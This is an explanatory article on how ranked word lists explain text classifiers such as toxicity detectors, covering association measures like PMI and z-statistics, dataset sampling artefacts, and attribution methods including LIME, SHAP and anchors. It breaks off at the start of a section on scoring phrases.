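# Concept-based explanation of text classifiers: which words and phrases drive a label

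## What does a ranked list of words say about a classifier?

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set. News sites and social networks use them to review comments, because people post far more than moderators can read. A modern classifier does arithmetic on long lists of numbers that people can't interpret, so researchers look for ways to describe its behaviour in ordinary words. One of the simplest is to give, for each label, a ranked list of the words and phrases most strongly tied to it.

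*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) gives a ranked list of words for a classifier that sorts online comments into "offensive" and "non-offensive". Its main text shows four entries under "offensive": *hypocrisy*, *troll*, *silly* and *hate*. A reader could draw different conclusions from this list. The words may be common in comments that people judged offensive. They may raise the classifier's score for "offensive" when they appear in a comment. Or they may be the reason comments get the label, which is what someone whose comment was removed would most want to know.

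### From a comment to a label

A classifier cannot do arithmetic on words, so the first step is to turn the comment into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector). A separate model, already trained on a large amount of text, produces the embedding and tends to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Păduraru and colleagues used an embedding model called mGTE and trained a single layer of weights, known as a linear probe, on its embeddings.

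The layer holds one vector of weights for each class, which here means one for "offensive" and one for "non-offensive". To score a comment, the classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching weight and adds up the products. The result, after scaling, is the class's logit, its raw score:

$$z_k(x) = \tau \, w_k \cdot M(x)$$

Here *x* is the comment, *M(x)* its embedding, *w_k* the weights of class *k*, and *τ* a fixed scaling factor, which Păduraru and colleagues set to 100. They scale both vectors to length one, so the product *w_k · M(x)* measures how closely their directions match, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

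Suppose that a comment's embedding has a product of 0.52 with the "offensive" weights and 0.50 with the "non-offensive" weights. Multiplying these by 100 gives logits of 52 and 50, so the margin in favour of "offensive" is 2. The softmax function turns this margin into a probability of about 88% for "offensive". The label is the class with the larger logit, so margins of 0.1 and 10 produce the same label, and much of what happens inside the classifier can't be seen from its labels alone.

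### Words, concepts and kinds of explanation

The entries on a ranked list can be single words or n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words ("the bus lane" is a 3-gram). Many researchers prefer the term "concept". Păduraru and colleagues use it for a word or expression "with a well-defined semantic content", while others use it for broader ideas that have no fixed wording. For example, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, treat negative emotion as a concept and specify it with a set of example sentences.

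Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, illustrate this with a classifier of film reviews. A local explanation gives the reason the model predicted "negative" for one particular review. A global explanation describes how the model decides in general, for example by naming acting and plot as concepts its predictions depend on. An attribution is local because it is a number for how much one part of one text contributed to one prediction.

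A ranked list for a label is a global explanation because it doesn't refer to any particular comment. Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that researchers can build global explanations by combining many local ones or by using a method that is global from the start. BEE, the method that produced the "offensive" list, is global from the start because it compares candidate phrases directly with the weights of each class.

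### Data, scores and decisions

The conclusions that a reader might draw from *hypocrisy*, *troll*, *silly* and *hate* deserve separate names, because each needs its own evidence.

The data claim is that comments containing the word carry the label more often than other comments do. Anyone can check this by counting, and its truth doesn't depend on any classifier. The score claim is that adding or removing the word changes the classifier's margin. The decision claim is that the classifier would have given a different label without the word.

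An invented comment shows how these can differ: "The mayor is a troll, and those of us who hate the bus lane can see the hypocrisy." Suppose *troll*, *hate* and *hypocrisy* are all more common in offensive comments than in others, so the data claim holds for all three. Replacing the words one at a time and rerunning the classifier gives the margins below, which are also invented.

| Change to the comment | Margin for "offensive" | Label |
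|---|---|---|
| None | +0.6 | offensive |
| *hypocrisy* becomes *problem* | +0.6 | offensive |
| *hate* becomes *oppose* | +0.2 | offensive |
| *troll* becomes *lawyer* | −2.1 | non-offensive |

Only the data claim is true of *hypocrisy*, because the classifier's score does not respond to the word here. Both the data claim and the score claim are true of *hate*, which adds 0.4 to the margin. Measuring that contribution is one simple way to compute an attribution. But the classifier still labels the comment offensive without *hate*, so the decision claim is true only of *troll*. A list that ranked words by how often they occur in offensive comments could put *hypocrisy* first and still describe the data accurately.

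One weakness of the table is that its results depend on the chosen replacements. If *troll* had become *liar*, the margin might hardly have changed. "The label depends on this word" always means "compared with some alternative", and deleting the word is also an alternative, often an ungrammatical one. The table also covers only one comment. Changing a word could flip the label of this comment but not those of thousands of others, so an entry on a global list needs evidence from many comments before anyone can read it as a decision claim.

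*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates claims in much the same way, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association (does A correlate with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. The data claim is about association, the score claim needs an intervention, and the decision claim, when it concerns one particular comment, is a counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but they are mainly concerned with changes to a model's internal activations. Claims about words in a comment are easier to check, because anyone who can run the classifier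 can edit the comment and run it again.

Measurements on real models suggest that a concept can correlate strongly with a model's predictions but have little effect on them. Zhao and colleagues tested an existing method, ConceptSHAP, on a model that classifies film reviews. The concepts it extracted were enough to reproduce about 84% of the model's predictions, but removing one changed that figure by only 1.3 percentage points on average. Concepts from their own method, which they trained specifically to have an effect, changed it by about 11 points. They conclude that ConceptSHAP found features that merely correlate with the predictions. That is plausible, but removing one concept would also do little if several carried the same information, even if the model used them all.

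Păduraru and colleagues also note that some correlations in the data are harder to learn than the class itself, so the classifier may not learn them. They argue that methods based on how often a concept occurs can miss rare concepts that do affect the model, so they rank phrases by the classifier's weights. Such a ranking describes the model and so comes closer to the score claim than word counts can, but it scores each phrase on its own, outside any comment.

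### What "offensive" means in CivilComments

The data claim also depends on who labeled the comments and how. The comments come from CivilComments, a public dataset named after a commenting plugin for news sites. According to the *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, readers wrote them between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language sites. When the plugin shut down in 2017, its owners released the comments as an open archive. Jigsaw, a Google group that works on online discussion, then added labels.

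*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how paid raters labelled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Toxicity covers anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". The dataset contains 1,804,875 comments, of which 8% count as toxic.

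To combine several ratings into one label, users of the dataset first convert each rating to 1 if it is "Toxic" or "Very Toxic" and 0 otherwise, according to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023). The comment's toxicity score is the fraction of raters whose answer counts as 1. Most comments had about ten raters, and some had more than 100, as *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) labels a comment toxic if its score is 0.5 or more. One of its examples, a comment asking who would read a book by a woman, scores 0.83. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing how models cope with changing conditions, describes the rule as a majority vote. The two descriptions differ only when raters split evenly, which is not rare with ten raters.

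The yes/no label doesn't record how much the raters disagreed. A comment that half the raters found toxic gets the same label as one that appalled all of them, and the classifier trains on both as equally good examples.

Păduraru and colleagues call the two classes "offensive" and "non-offensive", but the raters answered a question about toxicity. The difference is small for *troll* but perhaps larger for *silly* or *hypocrisy*. A comment accusing a politician of hypocrisy may well seem disrespectful or unreasonable without being offensive in the everyday sense. The names also affect the classifier, because BEE starts each class's weights at the embedding of the class name before training.

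For a subset of 450,000 comments, raters also labeled the identities that each comment mentions. They answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and picked from lists covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to preselect some of these comments so that raters would see identity content often, so the subset is not a random sample. Toxicity in the subset varies a great deal by identity. Of the comments that mention homosexuality, 28.4% are toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mention women.

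### Spurious correlation

Those percentages describe the data correctly, but a classifier would be wrong to treat the word *gay* as a sign of toxicity. Researchers call this kind of link a spurious correlation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as an apparent relationship between two things that is due to coincidence or an outside factor.

Păduraru and colleagues trained a classifier to sort notes on chest X-rays by whether they report a finding. BEE ranked "chest examination" among the phrases tied to "no finding". The phrase is tied to that label because doctors name the disease in notes about sick patients, but in notes about healthy ones they often just mention that the examination showed no problem. The phrase itself carries no information about a patient's health. Yet when the researchers wrote a sentence in which a chest examination and a radiograph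 both found signs of disease, the classifier returned "no finding". When they added the phrase to every note, the share classified correctly rose by 2.1% for healthy notes and fell by 2.2% for notes with a finding. The average effect is modest, but the researchers measured it by changing the text, so it supports the score claim in a way that counting phrases could not.

It is much less obvious whether *hypocrisy*, *troll*, *silly* and *hate* are spurious in this sense. Păduraru and colleagues reserve the term for concepts "causally unrelated" to a class that still change the classifier's probabilities. Others use it more loosely. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined a random sample of 200 papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, would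 not hold on new data, would not be used by a human, or was harmful.

Nejadgholi and colleagues avoid the word for cases like these. They argue that negative emotion is relevant to abuse but not sufficient for it. "They are disgusting" may be abusive because of its last word, while a sentence about people being oppressed can express negative emotion without being abusive. A classifier that flags both sentences treats a relevant sign as conclusive. *Troll* and *hate* look far more like "disgusting" than like "chest examination". Someone who calls another commenter a troll is usually insulting them, and a classifier that gave the word no weight would probably be worse at detecting abuse.

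## Which words go with a label in the training data?

Checking whether a word goes with a label in the training data requires counting the comments that contain the word and how many of those have the label. Ranking words by these counts is harder, because the words that seem most strongly linked to a label often appear in very few comments.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 comments in a dataset are offensive. Word A occurs in 50 comments, 30 of them offensive. Word B occurs in only two, both offensive. Ranking words by the number of offensive comments that contain them would put A above B, but the word *the* above both. Researchers therefore compare each count with the count they would expect by chance.

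### Pointwise mutual information

The most common comparison is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid w)}{P(c)}$$

Here *P(w,c)* is the share of comments that contain word *w* and carry label *c*, *P(w)* is the share that contain *w*, and *P(c)* is the share that carry *c*. The second form, which is easier to use, divides the offensive share among comments with the word by the offensive share overall. For A the ratio is 60% over 10%, or 6, and its logarithm is 2.58 bits. For B it is 100% over 10%, or 10, which gives 3.32 bits. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) traces the measure to a 1990 paper by Church and Hanks and gives the example of the verb *drink*, which has high PMI with *coffee* as its object.

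PMI therefore ranks B first. No word in this dataset can score above 3.32, and every word that occurs only in offensive comments gets that score, including a misspelling that appears once. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that a strict PMI ranking would return words that appear only once, which is why people who use PMI add a minimum frequency.

A minimum frequency removes the rarest words, but the words just above the cutoff take their place. In *Fightin’ Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) discuss a published list of baby names that best signal educated parents. The list included only names that appeared at least ten times, and they suspect that most of them appeared about ten times.

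### Measuring the evidence

Gardner and colleagues use a z-statistic instead:

$$z^* = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of comments that contain the word, *p̂* is the share of those comments that have the label, and *p₀* is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. With *p₀* at 10%, it is about 4 percentage points for A and 21 for B. A's share is 50 points above *p₀* and B's is 90, so A scores 11.8 and B scores 4.2. A scores higher despite its smaller share because it occurs in more comments, and the typical chance deviation shrinks in proportion to the square root of *n*.

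B belongs low in the ranking because many harmless words could match its record by chance. Two unrelated comments would both be offensive one time in a hundred, so if 5,000 harmless words each occur in exactly two comments, about 50 of them will look just like B. The probability that 30 or more of A's 50 comments would be offensive by chance is below one in 10¹⁷. Even a score of 4.2 is too high for B, because the statistic relies on an approximation that only holds for large *n*. That score would imply a probability of about one in 90,000, when the actual probability is one in a hundred.

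The choice of *p₀* matters a great deal. Gardner and colleagues set it to one half for two labels and one third for three, because they assume that no single word should reveal the label in a language understanding task. With one half, A and B would tie at 1.41. For comments, the base rate is the sensible choice because only a small minority are offensive. Gardner and colleagues' assumption also fits moderation badly, which they partly concede. They write that a link between *amazing* and positive film reviews is useful to someone who wants accurate classifications, and misleading only to someone who wants to test whether a machine understands language.

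The z-statistic has the opposite weakness to PMI, because it can rank a common word with a weak link to a label above a rare word with a strong one. In CivilComments, where 8% of comments are toxic, a word that occurred in 200,000 comments, 8.2% of them toxic, would be barely linked to toxicity but have a z-statistic of 3.3. A word that occurred in 20 comments, five of them toxic, would score only 2.8, although its toxic share is about three times the base rate. PMI measures how strong a link is, while the z-statistic measures how strong the evidence is that the link exists, so neither gives the right list on its own.

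### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe and colleagues looked for words that set Democrats apart from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. Simple measures did poorly. Ranking words by the difference in how often each party used them put *to* and *the* at the top. Ranking them by the ratio of the parties' odds put obscure words there instead. The odds of using *April* were 7.4 times higher for Republicans, compared with 5.4 times for variants of *baby*. Deleting common words by hand would have removed *her*, which surely matters in that debate.

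Their solution compares the log-odds of a word in two bodies of text after adding some imaginary text to each. For offensive and other comments it reads:

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w+\alpha_w}{n+\alpha_0-y_w-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y'_w+\alpha_w}{n'+\alpha_0-y'_w-\alpha_w}$$

The word occurs *y_w* times among the *n* words of the offensive comments, and *y′_w* times among the *n′* words of the others. The imaginary text has *α₀* words, of which *α_w* are the word in question. Statisticians call these numbers a Dirichlet prior. The prior is "informative" when *α_w* follows the word's frequency in general, so that the imaginary text contains many copies of *the* and few of *nuclear*. The last step divides by the approximate standard error:

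$$\zeta_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y'_w+\alpha_w}}}$$

To apply this to A and B, suppose that every comment is 50 words long, that neither word occurs twice in one comment, and that the prior adds 10,000 words to each side, including one A and 0.04 of a B. The log-odds difference is then 2.4 for A and 6.0 for B, so B still ranks higher. But the standard error is 0.28 for A and 5.0 for B. Dividing each difference by its standard error gives 8.6 for A and 1.2 for B, which is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

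The prior pulls a word's rate on both sides toward its overall rate, which shrinks small differences. In the Senate speeches, dividing by the standard error alone left *the*, *of* and *be* among the top Republican words. With an informative prior, word stems such as *infant*, *brutal* and *brain* replaced them. The size of the prior is a judgement, and Monroe and colleagues chose about 500 words per party per day. *DLM-SWAI* (2026) still scores words this way to steer what a language model writes, with toxic and non-toxic text as one of its cases.

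### Words that occur together

All of these measures score each word separately, so a harmless word gets a high score if it often appears with insults. For example, if the dataset also contains word C, a name that people mostly mention while using the insult A, then C gets a high score too.

| Comments containing | Number | Offensive | Offensive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 40 | 24 | 60% |
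| A only | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| C only | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Neither | 9,940 | 969 | 9.7% |

C occurs in 50 comments, 25 of them offensive. Its PMI is 2.32 bits and its z-statistic is 9.4, so it would rank high on either list. But once we know whether a comment contains A, the presence of C barely changes the probability that the comment is offensive.

A bag-of-words logistic regression can pick this up. It is a classifier that ignores word order and gives each word a weight, or coefficient:

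$$z(x) = b + \sum_w \beta_w x_w$$

Here *z(x)* is the margin for "offensive", *b* is a starting value, and *x_w* is 1 if the comment contains word *w* and 0 if not. Training adjusts all the coefficients together to fit the labels as well as possible. On the comments in the table, A gets a coefficient of about 2.6 and C gets about zero.

Regression can separate the effects of A and C only because some comments contain one word without the other. If the two always appeared together, no method could determine from the data which of them mattered. A typical regression, which penalizes large coefficients, would split the weight equally between them, and both would rank lower. The penalty also limits the coefficient of B, which would otherwise grow without limit because B occurs only in offensive comments.

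Monroe and colleagues argue that ranking words by training a classifier gets cause and effect backwards, since senators choose words because of their party. This objection is weaker for toxicity, because raters assign the label after reading the words.

For the regression itself, the list of coefficients is exact. Adding a word to a comment changes the margin by that word's coefficient, whatever else the comment says, so the score claim follows from the formula without any experiment. The decision claim doesn't, because whether an extra 2.6 flips the label depends on the other words. Other additive models also give exact contributions. Anastasopoulos and Williams (2017), in *A Computational Framework for Multi-Modal Social Action Identification*, used naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up one log-ratio of word frequencies per word, to find tweets about protests. For each tweet, they could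 list exactly how much every phrase contributed. They treated "tear gas" as a single unit because the two words can suggest something unrelated to protests when taken separately.

Naive Bayes computes its weights directly from the counts, so it would treat A and C as two independent pieces of evidence. The same list can therefore be exact for one model and wrong for another trained on the same comments. The linear probe that Păduraru and colleagues trained on CivilComments also adds up weighted inputs, but its inputs are the numbers in an embedding, so no word has its own weight. The coefficients of a separate regression on the same comments would describe the data rather than the probe.

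### Words that entered through sampling

Counting has been most useful for finding faults in datasets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, ranked words by PMI in two collections of tweets. One was close to a random sample, and its top ten words for abuse were all swear words, slurs or insults. The other was Waseem and Hovy's, then the most used dataset for this task, and its top four words were *commentator*, *comedian*, *football* and *announcer*, none of which is abusive.

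This happened because Waseem and Hovy found their tweets by searching for terms likely to occur alongside abuse. The results included many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and a large share of those were sexist. Few tweets about football in general are sexist, but the dataset contained hardly any ordinary tweets about the sport.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random new tweets that mentioned *football* or *sport*. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, while the researchers judged that at most 5% were. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed abuse and false alarms, from 80.5 to 74.7 out of 100. The original classifier scored between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. Football does not explain all of that drop. Two users had written over 70% of the sexist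 tweets and one user 99% of the racist ones, so the classifier may also have learned their habits.

Collecting more tweets in the same way would not have helped. Gardner and colleagues model a dataset with two equally common labels, where the collector discards a fraction *r* of the examples that pair a given word with the "wrong" label. A remaining example that contains the word then has the other label with probability 1/(2 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5 that is two thirds, however large the dataset is.

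Keyword searches are still the usual way to collect examples of abuse. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 73 had used them. Random sampling is inefficient because abuse is rare. *HateDay* (2024) sampled tweets at random from a single day and found only 31 hateful ones for Kenya. CivilComments is an archive, so keyword searches did not skew its word counts, but those counts may still reflect what people were arguing about at the time.

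Raters can also introduce links between words and labels, regardless of how the texts were sampled. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews work by Sap and colleagues, who found that markers of African American English correlate with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. They also found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. Counting how often words occur with each label would reveal such a link but not its source.

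### Recent audits

Counting words is still a standard way to check a dataset. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) presents a toxicity dataset that looks balanced overall, with 47% of examples toxic, but the share is 75% for the target group "black" and 33% for "native american". *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) computes PMI between labels and runs of up to four words in a set of reasoning problems, then rewords the problems to see whether models had relied on phrases such as "a cause for". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) combines the PMI ratio with the logarithm of the number of times a phrase occurs with the label, to balance rare and frequent words. A phrase that occurs only once with the label scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

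The largest of these audits covers whole vocabularies at once. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained bag-of-words classifiers on 14 public safety datasets and measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Scores ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5. Wu and Wei conclude that words alone separate the labels in every dataset. That conclusion seems too strong for datasets near 0.70, where the classifier ranks about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. A high score also doesn't prove that a dataset is flawed, because words that belong with the label, such as insults in abusive text, would produce one too.

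These links proved hard to remove when they tried to build a better dataset. They had the language model Claude write pairs of harmful and harmless requests that shared as many words as possible. Every minute, a program counted the pairs in which each word appeared only in the harmful request and the pairs in which it appeared only in the harmless one. If the two counts differed by 30 or more, the program listed the word so that later pairs could correct the imbalance. By the end, there were roughly 520,000 pairs, and the count for *never* was still 13,896 higher on the harmful side. A round of edits reduced that difference to 7,377.

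### From the data to the model

None of these counts uses the classifier that a ranked list is supposed to explain. Sometimes the classifier has learned the same link between word and label, as the football tweets showed. *Interpreting Neural Network Hate Speech Classifiers* (Wang, 2018) found this in a neural network trained on other tweets, where one unit responded to sports and another to tweets in Dutch. The collectors had searched for the slurs *yankee*, which can also mean a baseball player, and *hoe*, which is Dutch for "how". *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) took group names such as *muslim* from the top coefficients of a logistic regression, then checked whether a neural model was also too sensitive to them.

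But a model may have learned very little of the association between words and labels in its training data. Gardner and colleagues tested this on SNLI and RTE, two datasets of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word to a trained model with no other text. On SNLI, the model's average probability for the label was between 8 and 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z-statistics than for those with the lowest. On RTE, the difference was 2.2 points.

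They attribute the gap to dataset size, since RTE has about a hundredth as much data. They also used a different model for each dataset, so size may not fully explain the gap, and a single word is an unusual input that might not show how a model treats the word in a sentence. Still, the model trained on RTE hardly responded to the words with the strongest statistical links to the label in that dataset.

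## How are word scores from single texts combined into one list?

Researchers can test words inside real comments instead of giving a classifier isolated words. A program scores how much each word contributed to each prediction, then combines thousands of these scores into one list. There are several methods for each step, and different methods can put very different words at the top of the list.

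### Splitting one prediction among its words

Suppose a classifier gives these margins for "offensive" to an invented comment and to shortened versions of it:

| Text | Margin |
|---|---|
| That silly troll again | +2.4 |
| That troll again | +2.0 |
| That silly again | +1.0 |
| That again | −1.0 |

The simplest method, called deletion or occlusion, is to remove one word, run the classifier again and record how far the margin falls. This gives *troll* a score of 1.4 and *silly* 0.4. The scores add up to 1.8, but removing both words lowers the margin by 3.4. Deleting one word at a time misses almost half of the combined effect because the remaining insult partly makes up for the missing one.

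LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, runs the classifier on many copies of the comment, each with a random combination of words removed. It then fits a linear bag-of-words model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. If every deleted word halves a copy's weight, the four texts above give *troll* a score of 1.9 and *silly* 0.9.

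SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats words as players on a team and uses a rule from game theory for dividing the team's winnings among them. The method starts with no words, adds them back one at a time and records how much each one raises the margin. It then averages these increases over every order. *Troll* adds 3.0 if it comes first and 1.4 if it comes after *silly*, so its Shapley value is 2.2. The value for *silly* is 1.2, and the two add up to exactly 3.4. A comment of 20 words has more than a million combinations, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample.

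The Anchor method, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, gives a yes or no answer. It holds one word in place while a language model replaces other words at random. The word is an anchor if the label nearly always survives:

$$\Pr[f(x) = f(d) \mid w \in x] \ge \tau$$

Here *f(d)* is the label of the original text, *x* is an altered copy that keeps the word *w* in its original position, and *τ* is a threshold such as 95%. Both *silly* and *troll* could be anchors, because either one alone keeps the margin above zero.

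All of these methods depend on what replaces the missing words. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) points out that deletion often leaves broken sentences unlike any the classifier saw in training. A change in the score may then come from the damage to the sentence rather than the missing word. If a language model fills the gap instead, predictable words look unimportant because the model often restores them. BERT, a common choice, guesses the hidden word correctly about half the time.

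Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2026), in *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue*, use LIME in a tool that helps programmers reword offensive comments before posting them on sites such as Stack Overflow. For each comment, LIME tests 500 altered copies and returns the five highest-scoring words. In "you and your stupid java answer", *stupid* scores 0.247 and no other word scores above 0.015. The tool rescales the five scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, then replaces words that score above 0.5. The researchers chose this cutoff after trials in which a higher one missed offensive words and a lower one caught harmless ones.

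The cutoff works well for *stupid*, but the rescaling always turns the top score into 1, so the tool will pick out a word even if no single word has much effect. That would be a problem for one of the examples of milder offence, which tells someone to do their own homework and contains no offensive word.

In *Offensive Language Detection Explained*, Risch, Ruff and Krestel (2020) compared naive Bayes, LIME and two methods that read scores from inside a neural network. They found that the more complex models classified offensive language more accurately and gave better explanations.

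### From many comments to one list

A list for a whole class needs one number per word, but a word has a different score in every comment. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) reports that many common tools average the absolute values of these scores. It calls the results "makeshift" because the local methods were not designed to describe a model as a whole.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, compared several formulas for combining anchors. *A⁺(w,c)* is the number of times word *w* is an anchor in texts that the classifier assigns to class *c*. *A⁻(w,c)* is the number of times it occurs in those texts without being an anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed the square root of the anchor count:

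$$G_{\mathrm{sq}}(w,c) = \sqrt{A^+(w,c)}$$

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, proposed an average, which here is the share of the word's occurrences that are anchors:

$$G_{\mathrm{av}}(w,c) = \frac{A^+(w,c)}{A^+(w,c) + A^-(w,c)}$$

A word that occurs once and is an anchor gets the highest possible average, 1.0. A word that is an anchor in 40 of its 80 occurrences gets only 0.5, although there is far more evidence that it matters. Using the square root of the anchor count reverses the order, giving the rare word 1 and the common one 6.3. A plain count of anchors would produce the same ranking, since a larger count always has a larger square root.

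Counting can also mislead, because the Anchor method sometimes selects words that don't drive the label. In a comment with several insults, the label may stay the same whichever word is kept, so even *the* can be selected as an anchor. This happens often with very common words, which inflates their counts.

Van der Linden and colleagues also proposed a version that penalizes words that are anchors for several classes:

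$$G_{\mathrm{h}}(w,c) = \left(1 - \frac{H_w - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) G_{\mathrm{sq}}(w,c)$$

*H_w* is the entropy of the word's square-root scores, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes. *H_min* and *H_max* are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. With two classes, the entropy is 0 if the word is an anchor for only one class and 1 bit if it is an anchor equally often for both.

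If the entropies cover that whole range, a word that is an anchor 40 times for "offensive" and 10 times for "non-offensive" keeps only 8% of its score, which falls from 6.3 to 0.5. A word that is an anchor just once keeps its full score of 1 and so ranks higher. But Mor and colleagues found that words are commonly anchors for at most one class, so the penalty changes little in practice.

Their own formula allows for accidental anchors. It assumes that some fraction of anchors are mistakes, and they set this fraction to one half. Before a final smoothing step that doesn't affect the order, the score is:

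$$\tilde{q}(w,c) = 2 \cdot \frac{A^+(w,c)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w',c)} - \frac{A^-(w,c)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w',c)}$$

This is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all other word occurrences. The table compares the formulas for three invented words in a class with 1,000 anchors and 100,000 other word occurrences.

| Word | Anchor in | Average | Square root | Mor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
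| A rare word | 1 of 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| An insult | 40 of 80 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.080 |
| *the* | 50 of 6,050 | 0.008 | 7.1 | 0.040 |

Only the last formula puts the insult first.

### What the formulas find in practice

Mor and colleagues tested the formulas on two sets of tweets, sorted by sentiment, and two sets of Amazon reviews, sorted into spam and non-spam. They removed the top 20 words for a class, one after another, and measured how far the classifier's probability for that class fell on average. The average formula did worst, and the other three did about equally well. However, this test favours common words, because removing rare words leaves most texts unchanged, no matter how much those words matter where they occur.

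The lists differ more clearly. For spam reviews of home goods, the average formula put *castle*, *boys*, *visited* and *wars* near the top. The square root gave *great*, *love* and *best*, but also *and*, *my* and *I*. The researchers' own formula gave *great*, *love*, *best* and *excellent*, with no such filler in the top ten. They argue that this list is more useful, which seems right, but they judged this by reading the lists because the removal test did not distinguish the two formulas. Their formula doesn't always remove filler, since its list for non-spam toy reviews included *but* and *it*.

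Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that listed words affect the classifier. *Small* was a top word for non-spam toy reviews, so they added the sentence "It is just a small item" to every spam review. Accuracy fell by 60%. When they used *usual* instead of *small*, it fell by only 8%. *Crisis* was a top word for negative tweets about the coronavirus. Adding a sentence with the word to tweets with the opposite label lowered accuracy by 62%, while the same sentence with *situation* instead lowered it by 2%.

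These results support the claim about scores and show that the words can also change the label. But the researchers wrote the sentences by hand and reported only eight of them, so it is unclear how often a typical word on the lists would have such a large effect.

Finding every anchor is also slow. The public version of the program took almost two days to process 10,000 texts, and better code cut this to a little over an hour. Mor and colleagues then made it up to 30 times faster with shortcuts such as choosing replacements from 50 candidate words instead of 500. The faster versions generally shared about 80% of their top words with the full version, so about four of the 20 words on a list may depend on settings unrelated to the classifier.

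### Scores with opposite signs

LIME and SHAP scores can be negative, and averaging their absolute values discards the sign. Suppose *thief* scores +2 in half of the comments that contain it and −2 in the other half, while *liar* always scores +1. The mean absolute score is 2 for *thief* and 1 for *liar*, so *thief* would come first on a list for "offensive" even though it lowers the score for that label as often as it raises it. An ordinary average would give *thief* a score of 0, which hides its effect on individual comments. Averaging the positive and negative scores separately would avoid both problems.

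Malik (2026), in *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu*, trained a classifier on Urdu comments from Facebook and ranked words by their absolute SHAP scores in the offensive test comments. The top five, in translation, were *curse* (17.2), *thief* (8.7), *forbidden* (6.7), *dogs* (4.3) and *dog* (4.0). In a comment that calls someone the biggest thief, *thief* scored +0.52. In "He is not a thief, but a good person", it scored −4.3, a strong push toward "non-offensive". That comment did not affect the list, which covers only offensive comments. If the list had covered all comments, the −4.3 would have raised *thief* in the ranking as much as a score of +4.3.

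It is also unclear how Malik combined the scores, which he describes as means in the text but labels as aggregates in the table. They look more like totals, because a mean of 8.7 would be surprisingly high for a word that scored 0.52 in the offensive example. Totals favour frequent words, as counting anchors does.

All five words are plausible signs of offence, but a list of the top five doesn't show that the scores within single comments are less convincing. In the comment about the biggest thief, the Urdu word for *is* scored 0.51, almost as much as *thief*. Malik suggests that the classifier may partly rely on patterns specific to this set of comments, but adds that SHAP itself could be the cause and that four examples are too few to show how common the problem is.

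### Scoring phrases

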